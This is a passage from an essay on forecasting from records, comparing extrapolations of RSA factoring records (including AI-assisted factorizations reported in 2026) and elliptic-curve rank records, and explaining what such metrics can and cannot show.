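The formula has worked well for small increases in the size of the number. It implies that factoring an 829-bit number takes 2.7 times as much work as factoring a 795-bit one. The team that factored RSA-250, an 829-bit number, had factored a 795-bit number three months earlier, using about 1,000 core-years (a core-year is one processor core running for a year). RSA-250 took them roughly 2,700 core-years (Schneier, 2020, *RSA-250 Factored*).

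*Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years (years of work by one graphics processor), equivalent to about 1,100 processors running throughout. Thirty times as much work, or 900 GPU-years, would take ten months on the same machines and about a month on 10,000 processors.

Most of the work of factoring a large RSA number is sieving, which can be split among separate machines and done whenever they are idle. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, says that Weis used idle GPUs. But the algorithm also has to solve an enormous system of equations, which requires machines that have enough memory to hold the system and can exchange data constantly. For RSA-250, this step took only 250 of the 2,700 core-years. At 1024 bits, it could still stop someone who has many scattered processors but no suitable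 cluster.

A forecaster who ignored all this and extended the record in bits would get a date that depends almost entirely on the baseline:

| Baseline | Bits gained per year | Reaches 1024 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 512 to 768 bits, 1999–2009 | 26 | 2031 |
| 829 to 896 bits, February 2020 to September 2026 | 10 | 2039 |
| 862 to 896 bits, 3–19 September 2026 | 776 | November 2026 |

The last date has already passed. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a monitoring website, still gave 896 bits as the public record on 1 December.

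*New record in the area of prime number decomposition*, the press release for the 768-bit factorization of 2009, contains a forecast of this kind. Based on the records since 1999, it described as reasonable the expectation that 1024-bit keys would be similarly vulnerable within a decade. Ten years later the record was 795 bits. The formula for the work required gives about 1,200 times as much computation for 1024 bits as for 768. But the 2020 record used only 2,700 core-years, though on newer processors, compared with just under 2,000 for the 768-bit number. Twenty-seven years of records are enough to support a forecast of a few years, but they reflect how much computing people chose to use as well as what they could do.

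The formula for the computation required therefore gives a better forecast than the curve does. Anyone with several thousand suitable GPUs could factor a 1024-bit number in a few months, so the date depends on when someone decides to do it. Someone may already have done it in secret, and the metric would not show it because it covers only published results.

New methods could also make the formula too pessimistic. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor these keys and cut the cost of forging signatures. An attacker who only wants to forge a signature may not have to wait for the factoring record to reach 1024 bits.

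Kovacs reports that 2048-bit keys remain secure. The record number has 44 per cent as many bits as such a key, but factoring it took only one part in 35 billion of the work. At Weis's rate, a 2048-bit number would take about a trillion GPU-years, so a million GPUs would need a million years. The number field sieve could in principle factor a number of any size, but 2048 bits is beyond its reach in practice. Breaking such a key would take a much better algorithm or a large quantum computer, and another record at 900 or 950 bits would be very little evidence of when either will arrive.

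### The rank of elliptic curves

An elliptic curve is the set of solutions to an equation such as y² = x³ + Ax + B, where A and B are rational numbers (whole numbers or fractions). Quanta Magazine explains that mathematicians are especially interested in the curve's rational points, whose x and y are both rational. Combining two rational points gives another. The rank is the number of independent points needed to generate all the rest, leaving aside a finite set of points that give only points in the same set when combined with each other. A curve has infinitely many rational points exactly when its rank is above 0.

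The record rank for an elliptic curve was 28 from 2006 until 2024, when Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank at least 29. In August 2026 Claude, working with Levent Alpöge and Ava Howell, reached 30 and then 31, according to Epoch AI's *Elliptic Curves over Q of Large Rank*. Bischoff's *AI steals mathematicians' record for most complicated curve* contrasts the days Claude needed with the years mathematicians had spent searching. By 17 October Elkies, Klagsbrun and Samuel Li had retaken the record with a curve of rank at least 32.

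If the goal is to find an elliptic curve of rank 35, the metric measures the goal directly, and the only problem is to forecast the record. The two obvious baselines give very different dates. At the pace from 2006 to 2024, when the record rose by one in eighteen years, it would reach 35 around 2080. At the 2026 pace of three ranks in under three months, it would reach 35 by early 2027.

Mathematicians care much more about whether ranks are bounded, that is, whether there is some number that no curve's rank exceeds. No value of the metric answers this question. A curve of rank 32 shows only that any bound must be at least 32. To show that ranks are unbounded, someone would have to prove that for every number, some curve has a higher rank, and no list of records can prove that. A century without a new record would not prove that ranks are bounded either, because the search methods might just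 have reached their limit.

The metric is also hard to determine exactly at these values. *Rank ≥ 32* (2026), a page on Andrej Dujella's website, lists 32 independent points on the new curve, so the rank is at least 32. Ruling out a 33rd is harder. theHigherGeometer (2026) notes that the rank is exactly 32 if the generalised Riemann hypothesis and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are both true, and that this is the only known example.

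An analogy suggests that the record cannot keep rising forever. In 2016 Jennifer Park, Bjorn Poonen, John Voight and Melanie Matchett Wood proposed a model that treats the ranks of elliptic curves like a property of certain random matrices. It predicts that only finitely many curves have a rank above 21, so ranks would be bounded. The analogy is reasonable by Bartha's conditions, because the model is also consistent with other conjectures about how typical curves behave. But record-breaking curves are not typical, which may be a critical difference. People find them by searching special families, and a random model may not capture whatever makes those families special.

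The new records do not refute the model, since a few curves with ranks from 29 to 32 could be among the finitely many exceptions. Infinitely many curves of rank 22 would refute it, even though 22 is far below the record.
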